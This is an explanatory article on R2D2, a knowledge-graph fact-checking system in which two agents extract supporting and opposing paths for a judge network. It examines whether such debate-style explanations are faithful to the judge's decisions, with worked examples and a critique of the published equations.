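# Explaining a classifier's decision by opposing arguments, and testing the explanations with users

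## What is being explained, and why by two opposing sides?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, or statements into true or false. Many of the most accurate classifiers are neural networks, which return an answer without giving reasons for it. Researchers in explainable AI have proposed many ways to supply those reasons. One of them uses two additional programs, called agents. One agent selects evidence for a decision and the other selects evidence against it, and then a judge (another classifier or a person) weighs the evidence.

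Hildebrandt, Quintero Serna and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs with Debate Dynamics*, described the best-documented system of this kind, R2D2, short for "Reveal Relations using Debate Dynamics". R2D2 checks facts. One of the debates printed in the paper is about whether the physicist Richard Feynman had the nationality USA, and each side's argument has two steps:

| | First step | Second step |
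|---|---|---|
| Supporting agent | Richard Feynman, lived in, Queens | Queens, located in, USA |
| Opposing agent | Richard Feynman, has ethnicity, Russian people | Russian people, geographic distribution, Republic of Tajikistan |

Both agents take their material from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Queens, located in, USA). When the graph is drawn as a network, the subjects and objects, called entities, are nodes, and the relations are labelled arrows between them. A path is a chain of triples in which each one starts where the previous one ended, so every row of the table is a path of length two. These graphs can be very large. Google's contains more than 18 billion facts, according to Hildebrandt and colleagues. Most knowledge graphs lack many true facts, and some contain false ones. By the usual convention, a missing triple counts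 as unknown, not false.

Triple classification is the task of deciding whether a query triple, such as (Richard Feynman, nationality, USA), is true. In R2D2, a neural network called the judge makes this decision. It takes in the paths from both agents, together with the relation and object of the query, and returns a number between 0 and 1. If the number is above a set threshold, the triple counts as true. The agents learn by trial and error which paths shift this number in their favor.

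The opposing argument about Feynman is slightly odd. It doesn't contradict the supporting argument, since a person can have Russian ethnicity and American nationality, and the step to Tajikistan adds almost nothing. But the opposing agent can only follow links already in the graph, so unless the graph contains errors, it can only choose which true facts to show. The supporting argument isn't proof either, since many people who live in Queens don't have American nationality. Both paths are weak statistical evidence, because American nationality is either more common or less common than usual among people with such a path.

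### Why the usual classifiers are black boxes

Most classifiers for this task use embeddings rather than a debate. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that the classifier learns for each entity and relation. The classifier scores a triple from its three vectors. TransE, a well-known example, adds the relation's vector to the subject's vector and checks how close the result is to the object's vector. When Hildebrandt and colleagues tuned TransE on FB15k-237, a benchmark graph with 14,541 entities, the best version used 32 numbers per entity.

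Suppose TransE gives the Feynman triple a high score. Anyone can print the 32 numbers for Feynman, the 32 for "nationality" and the 32 for the USA, and redo the sum by hand. But training has packed whatever the graph holds about Feynman into the same 32 numbers, and no single number stands for his address or his ethnicity. People call such a classifier a black box because users can inspect the arithmetic but can't tell from it which facts produced the score. A curator who doubts the triple can do little more than accept the score or ignore it.

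### Explaining afterwards, or deciding on the explanation itself

There are two broad ways to explain a classifier's decision. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure, applied to a trained classifier, that works out what the output depended on, either from the outside or from the classifier's gradients. A built-in explanation consists of the inputs the classifier itself uses to decide, so it needs no second procedure.

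Three post-hoc methods are the standard points of comparison. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which switches parts of an input on and off (words in a text, patches in an image) and records the classifier's output for each altered version. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving the most weight to versions close to the original. The linear model is a surrogate, a second model that imitates the classifier, and its few coefficients are the explanation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Each feature's share is the average change in the expected output when its value becomes known, over all the orders in which the features could become known. The shares add up to the difference between the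 classifier's average output and its output on this input. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name for image networks. It measures how strongly the score for a class responds to each grid of detected features in the network's last convolutional layer, adds up the grids with those weights, and keeps only the positive part. The result is a coarse heat map of the regions that count in favour of that class.

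R2D2 belongs with the built-in explanations because its judge bases its decision on the same paths that the user sees. It therefore explains its own judge, not TransE or any other classifier already in use. A company that relies on TransE to clean up its knowledge graph would learn nothing about TransE from an R2D2 debate on the same triple, even if both gave the same answer. Explaining an existing classifier would take a further step, such as training the judge to reproduce that classifier's outputs instead of the true labels, and then measuring how often it does. The judge would then be a surrogate and, as with LIME's linear model, we would need evidence that it is faithful to the classifier.

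A built-in explanation can help users find and correct the error behind a wrong decision. Hildebrandt, Quintero Serna and colleagues (2020) give a hypothetical example in *Debate Dynamics for Human-comprehensible Fact-checking on Knowledge Graphs*, the shorter workshop version. The judge rejects the triple (Barack Obama, nationality, USA), and the user sees that one agent had cited a birth in Kenya, a false fact added to the graph from an unreliable web page. The user enters the correct birthplace, Hawaii, and the classification changes. A TransE score alone would not show the user which fact to check.

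### Faithful and plausible are different things

An explanation can be unfaithful or implausible, and these two failures have little to do with each other. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that led to the classifier's output, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people.

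Suppose a classifier accepts every claim of American nationality about a person with more than fifty links in the graph, because the well-documented people in its training data were mostly Americans. It accepts the Feynman triple for this reason. "He lived in Queens, and Queens is in the USA" would be a plausible explanation but an unfaithful one, since the classifier didn't use his address. "His node has more than fifty links" would be faithful and would expose the classifier's fault, but it wouldn't persuade anybody that Feynman was American.

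For Jacovi and Goldberg, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. In their example, a judge in court relies on a model's prediction of reoffending and mistakes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. Language models have made this concern more pressing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on the explanations that language models give for their own answers, cites two studies from the same year in which people often found such explanations persuasive even though the answer was wrong. Faithfulness is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Researchers use indirect tests instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

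Jacovi and Goldberg warned that a claim of built-in interpretability needs the same tests of faithfulness as any post-hoc method. They cited attention, the mechanism by which a language network weights the words of its input. Many researchers treated the weights as a built-in explanation until others showed reasons to doubt it. In R2D2, the judge never receives the subject of the query, so it has to rely on the paths. But it processes those paths as embeddings, while the user reads them as sentences, so the user's interpretation of a path may not match how the judge uses it.

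Explanations can help users in a test even when they misrepresent how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg described a fictional system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. People would soon do better with these highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation would reliably signal an error, but none of the highlights would show what the model had used. So evidence can be informative about the truth, be faithful to the classifier, or help people understand the classifier, and success on any one of these does not guarantee the others. Showing people the paths about Feynman and asking whether he was American can test whether the paths are informative. Testing whether people understand the judge requires asking them to predict its answers, including the wrong ones, which is called forward simulation.

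### The case for an opponent, and a worry about it

So far nothing requires two agents. One could select the paths that best support the answer and leave it there.

A one-sided selector doesn't show how strong the evidence for the alternative is. Suppose an exchange student from Oslo spent a year in Queens. When the selector searches for the best evidence that she is American, it returns the same path as it did for Feynman, that she lived in Queens and Queens is in the USA. It leaves out that she was born in Oslo, went to school there and votes there, even if the graph records all of this. Two cases of very different strength therefore look the same to the user, and only a search for opposing evidence would distinguish them.

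Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, made a related complaint about methods that pick out the decisive words in a text. A product review usually contains praise and criticism, and a single selection lumps them together, so they trained their method to make a separate selection for each possible verdict. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objected to the practice of recommending an answer and then defending it. He compared it to a friend, Bluster, who always announces the right decision and the reasons for it, and preferred Prudence, who asks what you have in mind and offers evidence for and against. When Miller asked the audience of a talk to choose, three people out of more than a hundred wanted Bluster. The story fairly obviously favours Prudence, though, and the vote doesn't show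 which friend would help people decide better. Miller's proposal goes further than R2D2, since Prudence never gives a verdict and R2D2's judge always does. Hildebrandt and colleagues made the strongest claim for their own design. In a remark about MINERVA, an earlier system that sends out a single agent to find paths, they said that only active search on both sides lets users reach a well-informed decision.

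Post-hoc methods can also show evidence against a decision. In Ribeiro and colleagues' opening example, LIME explains a diagnosis of flu by showing that sneezing and headache count for it and the absence of fatigue counts against it. SHAP values can be negative in the same way. Even Grad-CAM, which discards the negative part, can draw a second map for a rival class, so that a user can compare the regions for "cat" with the regions for "dog". *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, a survey by Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), nevertheless classes LIME and SHAP as attributive explanations, which give the reasons for an outcome, and separates these from contrastive explanations, which also address the reasons against it. The distinction has some merit because a negative weight in LIME means that a feature lowered this classifier's score, whereas an opposing agent searches for the best available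 case that the answer is wrong.

R2D2 assigns its agents opposing sides, which many systems now described as debate do not. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), a fact-checking system, two language-model agents answer the question independently, one using a fixed collection of documents and the other using live web search. They then revise their answers after seeing each other's, and a judge steps in only if they fail to agree. *Harnessing Diverse Perspectives* (2025) has four agents discuss whether a triple in a knowledge graph is an error and then vote. In both systems, the agents may change their answers, and none is assigned to oppose the others. If they all start with the same answer, the arguments against it may never come up.

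A fixed opponent can mislead users because it always presents some evidence, however weak. In the published experiments, each R2D2 agent supplies three paths per debate, whether or not its position is true. Hildebrandt and colleagues suspect that agents often struggle to find meaningful evidence when arguing for the false position. A user who looks up an obvious fact may therefore see three good paths beside three poor ones, in columns of equal length. Journalists call this false balance. Users who know that ethnicity and nationality can differ will dismiss the path to Tajikistan, but others may conclude that Feynman's nationality is in dispute.

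A weak opposing argument can still be informative. If an agent with every incentive to oppose finds nothing better than Tajikistan, the case against must be thin. But this inference holds only if the agent searches well. A poor search can produce the same weak path as a real lack of counter-evidence, and the user has no obvious way to tell which of the two produced it.

The effect of false balance in these displays has been argued but not measured. The closest evidence is indirect. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that people made more accurate decisions when given evidence for and against a hypothesis than when given a recommendation, but under-reliance, the tendency to disregard the machine when it is right, rose slightly. False balance would tend to increase under-reliance, but so would the absence of a recommendation. A designer could try to correct the balance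 by showing the judge's score beside each path, since R2D2 already computes one for every argument. The user would then see that the judge scores Tajikistan low, but would no longer be weighing the evidence independently of the judge.

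## How do two agents extract arguments from a knowledge graph?

R2D2 adapts MINERVA, the single-agent system mentioned earlier. *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer* (Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2017) introduced MINERVA to answer questions with a missing object, such as (Malala Yousafzai, shares Nobel Prize with, ?). The agent starts at Malala's node and follows one link at a time. A successful walk goes from Malala to the Nobel Peace Prize 2014 and then to Kailash Satyarthi, who shared it. The agent receives a reward of 1 if its walk ends at the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Earlier systems collected paths by random walks that ignored the question, whereas MINERVA's agent learns which links to follow for each relation. The walk also serves as an explanation, since a user can read how the agent reached the answer.

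This reward works because the answer to the question is an entity the agent can reach. In triple classification, the query already names both entities, and the task is to decide whether the triple is true. Rewarding an agent for getting from Feynman to the USA wouldn't help much, because a foreigner who once worked at an American university is also only a few links away from the USA. Such a reward would help an opposing agent even less, since no node in the graph stands for "not American". Hildebrandt and colleagues therefore let the paths end anywhere and had a judge score them.

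| | MINERVA | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find the missing object | Decide whether a complete triple is true |
| Agents | One | Two, with opposite goals |
| What an agent knows of the query | Subject and relation | Subject, relation and object |
| Reward | 1 for ending at the answer, otherwise 0 | The judge's score for the agent's paths, with the sign reversed for the opposing agent |
| Source of the answer | The node where the walk ends | The judge |

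### How an agent builds a path

An R2D2 agent's state is its current node and the query triple. Its possible actions are the links leaving that node, each paired with the entity at the other end. The agents can follow every link in both directions, so an agent in the USA can go back to Queens. Das and colleagues considered these inverse links important in MINERVA because they let the agent undo a wrong step.

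Every node also has a self-loop, a link from the node back to itself. All paths have the same number of steps, but an agent can make a shorter argument by taking the self-loop and staying where it is. Some of the published arguments contain a single fact, such as that a person died in Sunderland, presumably because the agent used a self-loop for its other step.

The agents have many paths to choose from, even when the paths are short. In the version of FB15k-237 that Das and colleagues used, an entity has about 20 links on average. With 20 options at each step, there are 400 possible two-step paths, and an agent can present only three of them.

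Before each step, the agent computes a probability for every available link:

hₜ = LSTM([aₜ₋₁, q])

dₜ = softmax(Aₜ · W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · hₜ))

An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of it, here the vector hₜ. Its input at each step is aₜ₋₁, the embeddings of the relation and entity from the agent's previous step (all zeros at the start), together with q, the embeddings of the query's subject, relation and object. W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix Aₜ has one row for each link that leaves the current node, so multiplying by it gives one number per link. Softmax converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Because Aₜ grows and shrinks with the number of links, the same network can handle entities with few links, such as an obscure village, and entities with many,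 such as the USA.

The agent then draws a link at random according to these probabilities. At Feynman's node, a trained supporting agent might give "lived in Queens" a probability of 0.4 and "has ethnicity Russian people" a probability of 0.01. It would choose Queens far more often, but not every time, so two debates about the same triple can contain different arguments.

When the query is a true triple from the training data, the graph already contains the link in question. An agent could follow "nationality" from Feynman to the USA, and the judge would learn to look for that link, which is useless for a triple that the graph lacks. Hildebrandt and colleagues removed the validation and test triples from the graph, along with their inverses. They don't say whether they also hid each training triple while the agents were debating it, though a working system almost certainly has to.

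A debate has three rounds. In each round, the supporting agent produces a path and then the opposing agent does, with every path starting from the subject of the query. The researchers fixed the number of rounds at three but tried path lengths of one, two and three. Length two gave the best validation results in all four of their experimental settings, so a debate produces six arguments of two steps each.

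### How the judge reaches a verdict

The judge first turns each argument into a vector with a network f, which takes the embeddings of the two relations and two entities on the path, plus those of the query's relation and object. In the setting that worked best on FB15k-237, each embedding has 64 numbers, so f takes 384 numbers and returns 64. The judge and the two agents each learn their own embeddings, so Queens has three different vectors in R2D2.

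The judge then adds up the six argument vectors, y₁ to y₆, and computes its verdict t from the sum:

yₙ = f([path n, query relation, query object])

t = σ(w · ReLU(W · (y₁ + y₂ + … + y₆)))

Here W is a learned matrix and w is a learned vector that reduces the result to a single number. The sigmoid function σ maps this number to a value between 0 and 1. An input of 0 gives 0.5, large positive inputs give values near 1, and large negative inputs give values near 0.

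The judge adds the vectors, so the order of the arguments does not affect the verdict. The formula also has no label for which agent supplied an argument, so the path through Queens would count equally for American nationality whichever agent presented it. Hildebrandt and colleagues also tried judges with a recurrent network, which reads the arguments in sequence, but both the accuracy and the quality of the arguments got worse.

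The researchers hid the subject from the judge to keep its embedding of Feynman from affecting the verdict, but the published equations still allow an agent to take the self-loop on its first step, or to walk to Queens and straight back. In either case, Feynman is one of the entities on the path, so the judge receives his embedding.

The judge also scores each argument separately, and these scores serve as the agents' rewards:

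sₙ = w · ReLU(W · yₙ)

The supporting agent earns sₙ for each of its arguments, and the opposing agent earns −sₙ for each of its own. The formula has no sigmoid, so sₙ can be any number, and the neutral value is 0. The conference proceedings call the scores logits, the usual term for values before the sigmoid. The earlier workshop version by Hildebrandt and colleagues used a score between 0 and 1.

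### Why the separate scores don't add up to the verdict

The separate scores do not always show how much weight each argument has in the verdict, as a small invented example illustrates. Suppose each side makes one argument, and each argument vector has only two numbers. Let W be the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and let w be (1, −1). ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, and the score is then the first number minus the second.

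| | Vector | After ReLU | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting argument alone | (2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| Opposing argument alone | (−1, 1.5) | (0, 1.5) | −1.5 |
| Sum of both | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | −1 |

Each agent receives a reward of 1.5, because the opposing agent's reward is its score of −1.5 with the sign reversed. The score of the sum is −1, and σ(−1) is about 0.27. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the triple counts as false, even though the separate scores cancel out and would suggest a verdict of 0.5.

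The difference comes from the −1 in the opposing argument's vector. When the judge scores that argument alone, ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so it has no effect. When the judge adds the vectors first, the −1 cancels half of the supporting argument's 2 before the judge applies ReLU. In general, the separate scores are guaranteed to add up to the score of the sum only if the arguments never have opposite signs in the same position of W · yₙ.

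If the scores were displayed next to the paths, a user who saw 1.5 and −1.5 would expect a toss-up and get a fairly clear rejection. Deleting the opposing argument would raise the judge's score by 2.5, from −1 to 1.5, although the argument's own score was only −1.5. Real argument vectors have 32 or 64 numbers, so arguments can cancel in many more places. Hildebrandt and colleagues don't report how much the separate scores and the verdict differ in their trained models.

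### How the judge and the agents learn

The judge learns from triples labelled true or false. After each debate, a loss function measures how far the verdict was from the label, and training adjusts the judge's weights to reduce this loss. Hildebrandt and colleagues name the standard choice for this, cross-entropy, but the formula they print is something else. With φ as the label (1 for true, 0 for false) and t as the verdict, they give:

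φ · log t + (1 − φ) · (1 − log t)

The correct form is:

−[φ · log t + (1 − φ) · log(1 − t)]

The printed formula lacks the leading minus sign and has "1 − log t" where "log(1 − t)" belongs. Minimizing it would train the judge to be wrong. For a true triple, the printed loss is log t, which is lowest when t is close to 0. For a false triple, it is 1 − log t, which is lowest when t is close to 1. The correct loss is lower when the verdict is closer to the truth. For the verdict of 0.27 in the toy example, it is about 0.31 if the triple is false and about 1.31 if it is true. The error appears in both the preprint and the conference proceedings. It must be a misprint, because a judge trained on the printed formula could not have reached the published accuracy.

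A knowledge graph contains only triples that count as true, so Hildebrandt and colleagues had to make false ones. For each true triple, they generated one false triple by replacing the object with another entity that appears in the graph as an object of the same relation. This method could produce (Richard Feynman, nationality, Austria), since Austria is somebody's nationality, but not (Richard Feynman, nationality, Space Jam). A simple type check would catch the second triple, and the researchers didn't want to train on cases that easy.

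These false triples are only presumed false, since a triple missing from the graph counts only as unknown. If an actress has two nationalities and the graph lists one, the procedure may generate the other as a false triple, and training will then penalize the judge for a correct answer. Almost any method that learns from a knowledge graph has this problem.

The agents need a different way of learning. Choosing a link is an all-or-nothing event, so the training procedure can't compute how a slightly different choice would have changed the score. R2D2 uses REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The agent tries something, and the method makes the choices it took more probable if the reward was better than usual and less probable if it was worse. In its basic form, the update is:

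change in weights ∝ (G − b) · ∇ log π

G is the total reward for the agent's three arguments, π is the probability that the agent assigned to the choices it made, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. The baseline b is a moving average of past rewards. If an agent has averaged 2 per debate and then receives 3.5, the update makes all the steps in that debate more likely, including any useless ones. Useless steps also occur in debates that go badly, so their effect should average out over many trials, which is why R2D2 runs 20 debates for each training triple.

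An agent could settle on the first kind of path that works and never try anything else. R2D2 therefore uses entropy regularization, a small bonus for spreading probability over several links. MINERVA already used all of these techniques, including the 20 runs per example.

The agents never receive the true label, and they get no reward for being on the right side. Half the time, the supporting agent has to argue for a false triple, such as Feynman's Austrian nationality. The agents learn what counts as evidence entirely from the judge. If most award nominees in the graph are American, the judge may treat a nomination as evidence of American nationality, and the supporting agent will learn to cite nominations. Hildebrandt and colleagues acknowledge that the judge exploits such skews in the data.

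This dependence creates a problem at the start of training, when the judge's weights are still random and its scores are meaningless. The researchers therefore froze the agents at first and trained only the judge. The untrained agents move almost at random, but their paths can still be informative. A random step from Feynman's node may well land on Queens, and the judge can learn from that step regardless of which agent took it. Training then alternates between the judge and the agents. It took at most four hours in total on a machine with 48 processor cores.

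### How far is this a debate?

Hildebrandt and colleagues describe R2D2 as a formal debate, with a thesis, an antithesis, and rounds in which the agents take turns. They took the idea from *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. According to the workshop version's summary, the agents in that proposal take turns making short statements until a human can decide which of them gave the more convincing information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss.

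The agents in R2D2 don't compete directly in this way, because each earns rewards only for its own arguments. Both can do well in the same debate, as in the toy example, where each earned 1.5.

The agents also can't respond to each other. In the formulas above, an agent's choice of link depends on the query, its current node and its own previous steps. The opponent's paths don't appear anywhere. The paper's illustration, about whether Michael Jordan's profession was basketball player, is a little misleading in this respect:

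| | Supporting agent | Opposing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Plays for the Chicago Bulls, a team in the NBA | Plays a role in Space Jam, a children's movie |
| Round 2 | Plays for the Washington Wizards, a team in the NBA | Plays for the Chicago White Sox, a team in Major League Baseball |

By the paper's equations, the opposing agent would have been just as likely to choose the White Sox if the supporting agent's arguments had been only about Jordan's schooling. The choice of a baseball team therefore only looks like a reply to the two arguments about basketball teams.

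Taking turns therefore has no effect in R2D2. The judge's sum would be the same if the agents produced their paths at the same time, or if one finished all three before the other began. "Three rounds" means only that each agent supplies three paths. It is also unclear whether an agent takes its own earlier arguments into account, because the pseudocode sends the agent back to the subject before each new path, but Hildebrandt and colleagues don't specify whether the LSTM's memory is cleared as well. If it is, the three paths are independent draws from the same probabilities, and an agent may repeat itself. One published set of six arguments includes both "died in Sunderland" and "died in Sunderland, which is located in the United Kingdom", although these could have come from different agents.

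This description is based on the published equations and pseudocode. The misprinted loss shows that the equations don't always match what the researchers ran, so their released code is more reliable for details such as the LSTM's memory.

More recent experiments with language models are closer to what people usually mean by a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also uses three rounds, fixed positions and a judge, but it instructs each debater to point out flaws in the opponent's reasoning and counter the opponent's criticisms. A debater can therefore dispute the link between living in Queens and being American, whereas R2D2's opposing agent can only present another fact.

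Even if R2D2's agents had access to each other's paths, the short length of those paths would make it hard for them to rebut each other. The obvious answer to the argument from Queens is that plenty of people in Queens aren't American. As a path, this would take three steps: Feynman lived in Queens, another person also lived in Queens, and that person has Norwegian nationality. R2D2's paths have only two steps, so one could reach the other resident but couldn't show the user that she is Norwegian.

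The rewards don't encourage rebuttal either. In the toy example, the −1 in the opposing argument's vector acted somewhat like a rebuttal, since it weakened the supporting argument. If it were 0, making the vector (0, 1.5), the sum would become (2, 2) and the verdict would rise from 0.27 to 0.5, but the opposing agent would still earn 1.5. The judge can let one argument undercut another, but the agent gets no credit for finding one that does.

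Rewarding the agents for the joint verdict would fix this. If the supporting agent earned the score of the sum and the opposing agent earned its negative, the opposing agent would get 1 for the vector with −1 and 0 for the vector without it. The game would also become zero-sum. But each agent's reward would then also depend on its opponent's random choices, making it harder for the agent to learn which of its own paths were good. Scoring each argument separately makes the reward less noisy, which may justify the simpler design.

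The agents affect each other through the judge over thousands of training debates. Suppose paths about Russian ethnicity lower the judge's score, and the opposing agent starts to use them against true and false triples alike. The judge will learn to give these paths less weight, and the opposing agent will have to find better ones. The judge's new weights also change the scores of the supporting agent's paths. Within a single R2D2 debate, however, neither agent sees the other's paths before choosing its own.

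### What a user can do with the arguments

Hildebrandt and colleagues want users to take part in the decision. A user can read the six paths to trace the verdict back to its evidence, and can overrule the judge or request more arguments. The agents choose their links at random, so running them again may turn up different paths. In the workshop version, users can also enter arguments that the agents missed, as in the example of Barack Obama's birthplace.

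The judge's design makes such additions fairly simple. It encodes each argument separately and adds up the results, so in principle it can include a seventh path in the sum. The path must have two steps, one of which can be a self-loop, and the judge must already have embeddings for every entity and relation on it. A user can't use a town that isn't in the graph as evidence without further training. The judge was also trained on sums of six arguments, and adding a seventh makes the sum larger or smaller than those.

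Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest that users could also remove arguments that reveal a bias in the data, such as a path that infers someone's profession from their ethnicity. The judge can recompute its verdict from the remaining five arguments, but the user can't predict the change from the removed argument's own score, for the reason shown in the toy example. Removing the path also doesn't change the judge's weights, so the same bias can affect the next query. Neither version of the paper describes a way to feed a user's corrections back into training, and the researchers did not test these proposed interactions on users.

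## Do the extracted paths show why the judge decided as it did?

Hildebrandt and colleagues call R2D2 more interpretable than its competitors because the judge bases its decision "solely on mined arguments", meaning the paths that the agents extract. If the judge receives only six paths about Feynman, its conclusion about him must come from those paths. Researchers who work on text call this faithfulness by construction. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) describes a system in which one model selects some words in a document and a second model makes its prediction from those words alone. The other words can still affect the selection.

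A post-hoc method can cite a fact that the classifier never used. R2D2 rules out this error because the judge always receives the paths. But an input can determine the output without explaining it. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) gives an extreme example. The selector itself classifies a text as positive or negative, then passes on the first word if the text is positive and the first two if it is negative. The classifier only needs to count the words, so its prediction follows entirely from the selection, but a reader of those words learns nothing about why the text counted as positive.

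R2D2's agents have little incentive to use such a code, because they are not rewarded for being right and signalling the truth would often reduce their reward. The paths can still mislead users about the verdict in less extreme ways.

### What the judge may know about the people on a path

Another published debate is about whether Nelson Mandela was an actor:

| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
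| Supporting agent | Nelson Mandela, has friend, Naomi Campbell | Naomi Campbell, has dated, Leonardo DiCaprio |
| Opposing agent | Nelson Mandela, has profession, lawyer | Barrister, is a specialization of, lawyer |

The opposing argument is easy to follow, although a lawyer can also act. The supporting argument seems irrelevant because neither of its steps mentions acting. Hildebrandt and colleagues explain that the graph lists both Campbell and DiCaprio as actors, and that people tend to have friends in their own profession. Training can build this information into the judge's embeddings of the two celebrities, but the user sees only their names. A user who knows that both are actors can fill in the missing step. In Hetionet, a medical graph that the researchers also used, the missing step might be a fact about a gene that only a specialist would know.

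This explanation is a conjecture, since the researchers didn't check whether the judge's embeddings contain professions. The judge may instead have learned that anyone with a friend who dated somebody famous is likely to be an actor. In that case DiCaprio's profession wouldn't affect the decision, but the user would see the same path.

The problem is probably worse in a variant called R2D2+. It uses embeddings that TransE learned from the graph beforehand, so the vector for DiCaprio may reflect facts about him that never came up in a debate. R2D2+ was more accurate than R2D2 on both graphs where Hildebrandt and colleagues compared them, which suggests that the extra information affected the verdicts. R2D2+ therefore relies partly on TransE, one of the black boxes that R2D2 was supposed to improve on.

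### What the judge can tell from the query alone

The judge also receives the query's relation and object, in this case American nationality, and these can be enough for a good guess without the paths. Suppose a graph records one nationality for each of 1,000 people, 600 of them American, and 100 nationalities occur in total. The training data then contain 600 true triples about American nationality. R2D2 creates false triples by replacing each person's nationality with a different one, so only the 400 people who aren't American can be falsely listed as American. If each of the 99 alternatives is equally likely, about four of them will be. A judge that ignored the paths and accepted every triple about American nationality would be right on 600 of about 604.

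Hildebrandt and colleagues don't say how the procedure chooses the replacement. If it picked nationalities in proportion to how common they are, about 240 people would receive the USA, and the same rule would still be right in 600 of 840 cases, or 71%. Users may spot some biases by reading the arguments, but no path would show this one. It would also affect the judge's separate scores, which depend on the query's relation and object as well as on the path. A high score for "lived in Queens" may come more from the USA being a common answer than from Queens.

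An experiment on other models shows how little the content of a graph can matter. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested models that answer multiple-choice questions using the question text and a knowledge graph. They trained each model on the real graph and then corrupted the whole graph, for example by swapping relations between edges. On the OpenBookQA question set, a path-based model answered 66.8% correctly with the real graph and between 66.6% and 67.3% with the corrupted ones. Its accuracy was still 66.8% after the researchers deleted all but ten edges. A model without any graph got 62%, so having a graph helped, but its content hardly mattered. On a second set, CommonsenseQA, however, swapping relations lowered accuracy from 56.9% to 53.4%, the same as with no graph.

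R2D2's judge can't rely on a text in this way, and it needs the paths to distinguish one person from another. Running R2D2 on a corrupted graph would show how much of its accuracy depends on the facts that users read.

### Six paths on display, three hundred behind the verdict

The agents choose their links at random, so the judge's score varies from one debate to the next. To reduce this variation, Hildebrandt and colleagues ran 50 debates for each triple in their classification tests and averaged the scores. The verdict therefore depended on 300 sampled paths, presumably with many repeats, while a user sees only the six from a single debate. In their tests of knowledge graph completion, where the system ranks the possible objects for a query such as (Richard Feynman, nationality, ?), they ran 100 debates for each candidate, or 600 sampled paths.

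The debate shown to the user may even support the opposite decision. Suppose 30 of the 50 debates give a score of 0.8 and the other 20 give 0.2. The average is 0.56, so with a threshold of 0.5 the triple counts as true. But a user who sees one debate at random has a 40% chance of seeing one that would have led to a rejection on its own.

Since every score lies between 0 and 1, a single debate out of 50 can change the average by at most 0.02. The six displayed paths can matter more than that only if they also appear in other debates. A better display would list the most frequent paths across all 50 debates and how many debates each appeared in. If the system instead based its verdict on a single debate, the user would see every path behind the verdict, but the verdicts would be less stable. Hildebrandt and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between debates, so it is hard to tell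 how serious this problem is.

### Arguments that look irrelevant

Hildebrandt and colleagues read through the extracted paths and typically found reasonable arguments, but quite often also found ones that made no intuitive sense. In many paths, the first step contained most of the relevant information and the later steps seemed irrelevant. For example, one published argument starts with a person's South African nationality and adds that South Africa is a release region for *Men in Black 3*.

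The researchers suggest that the judge may ignore later steps, which would leave the agents without a useful reward for choosing good ones. If so, users who take *Men in Black 3* as part of the reason are mistaken, and the display should leave it out. But the judge may instead use information from the second step that users can't see, as it may have done with DiCaprio, and then leaving the step out would hide part of the real reason. Two-step paths gave better results in tuning, which is some evidence that second steps matter, but the researchers don't report how much better the results were.

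Evidence for a false position is hard to find. The researchers also blame this difficulty for the odd arguments, and it could mislead users in a less obvious way. One published set of arguments is about the false claim that a certain person is a Calvinist, and one of the arguments is that the person is married. The supporting agent may have offered this because it had nothing better. If agents often resort to such filler when a triple is false, the judge can learn to count the filler as evidence against the triple. Users would then dismiss the marriage as irrelevant, although it had helped the judge reject the claim.

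An argument that looks strange to people may therefore be one that the model used. Raman and colleagues asked three people to rate the paths that a model had weighted most heavily on questions it answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the paths from CommonsenseQA scored 0.36 for making sense and 0.08 for relevance, though the raters agreed only slightly. These ratings measure plausibility, but to find out whether a model relied on a path, researchers have to change the path and check whether the output changes.

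### Removing all of one agent's arguments

Hildebrandt and colleagues made one such change when they trained R2D2 on FB15k-237 with both agents but ignored one agent's arguments during testing. The number of triples that the judge classified as true rose by 18.8% with only the supporting agent's arguments and fell by 70.2% with only the opposing agent's. If these are relative changes, a judge that normally accepts 1,000 triples would accept 1,188 with only the supporting arguments and 298 with only the opposing ones.

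This is good evidence that each agent moves the judge in the intended direction. A judge that relied only on the query would have given the same results whichever agent the researchers left out. But totals over a test set can't show whether the path through Queens led the judge to accept the triple about Feynman. The supporting agent's other two paths might have been enough without it.

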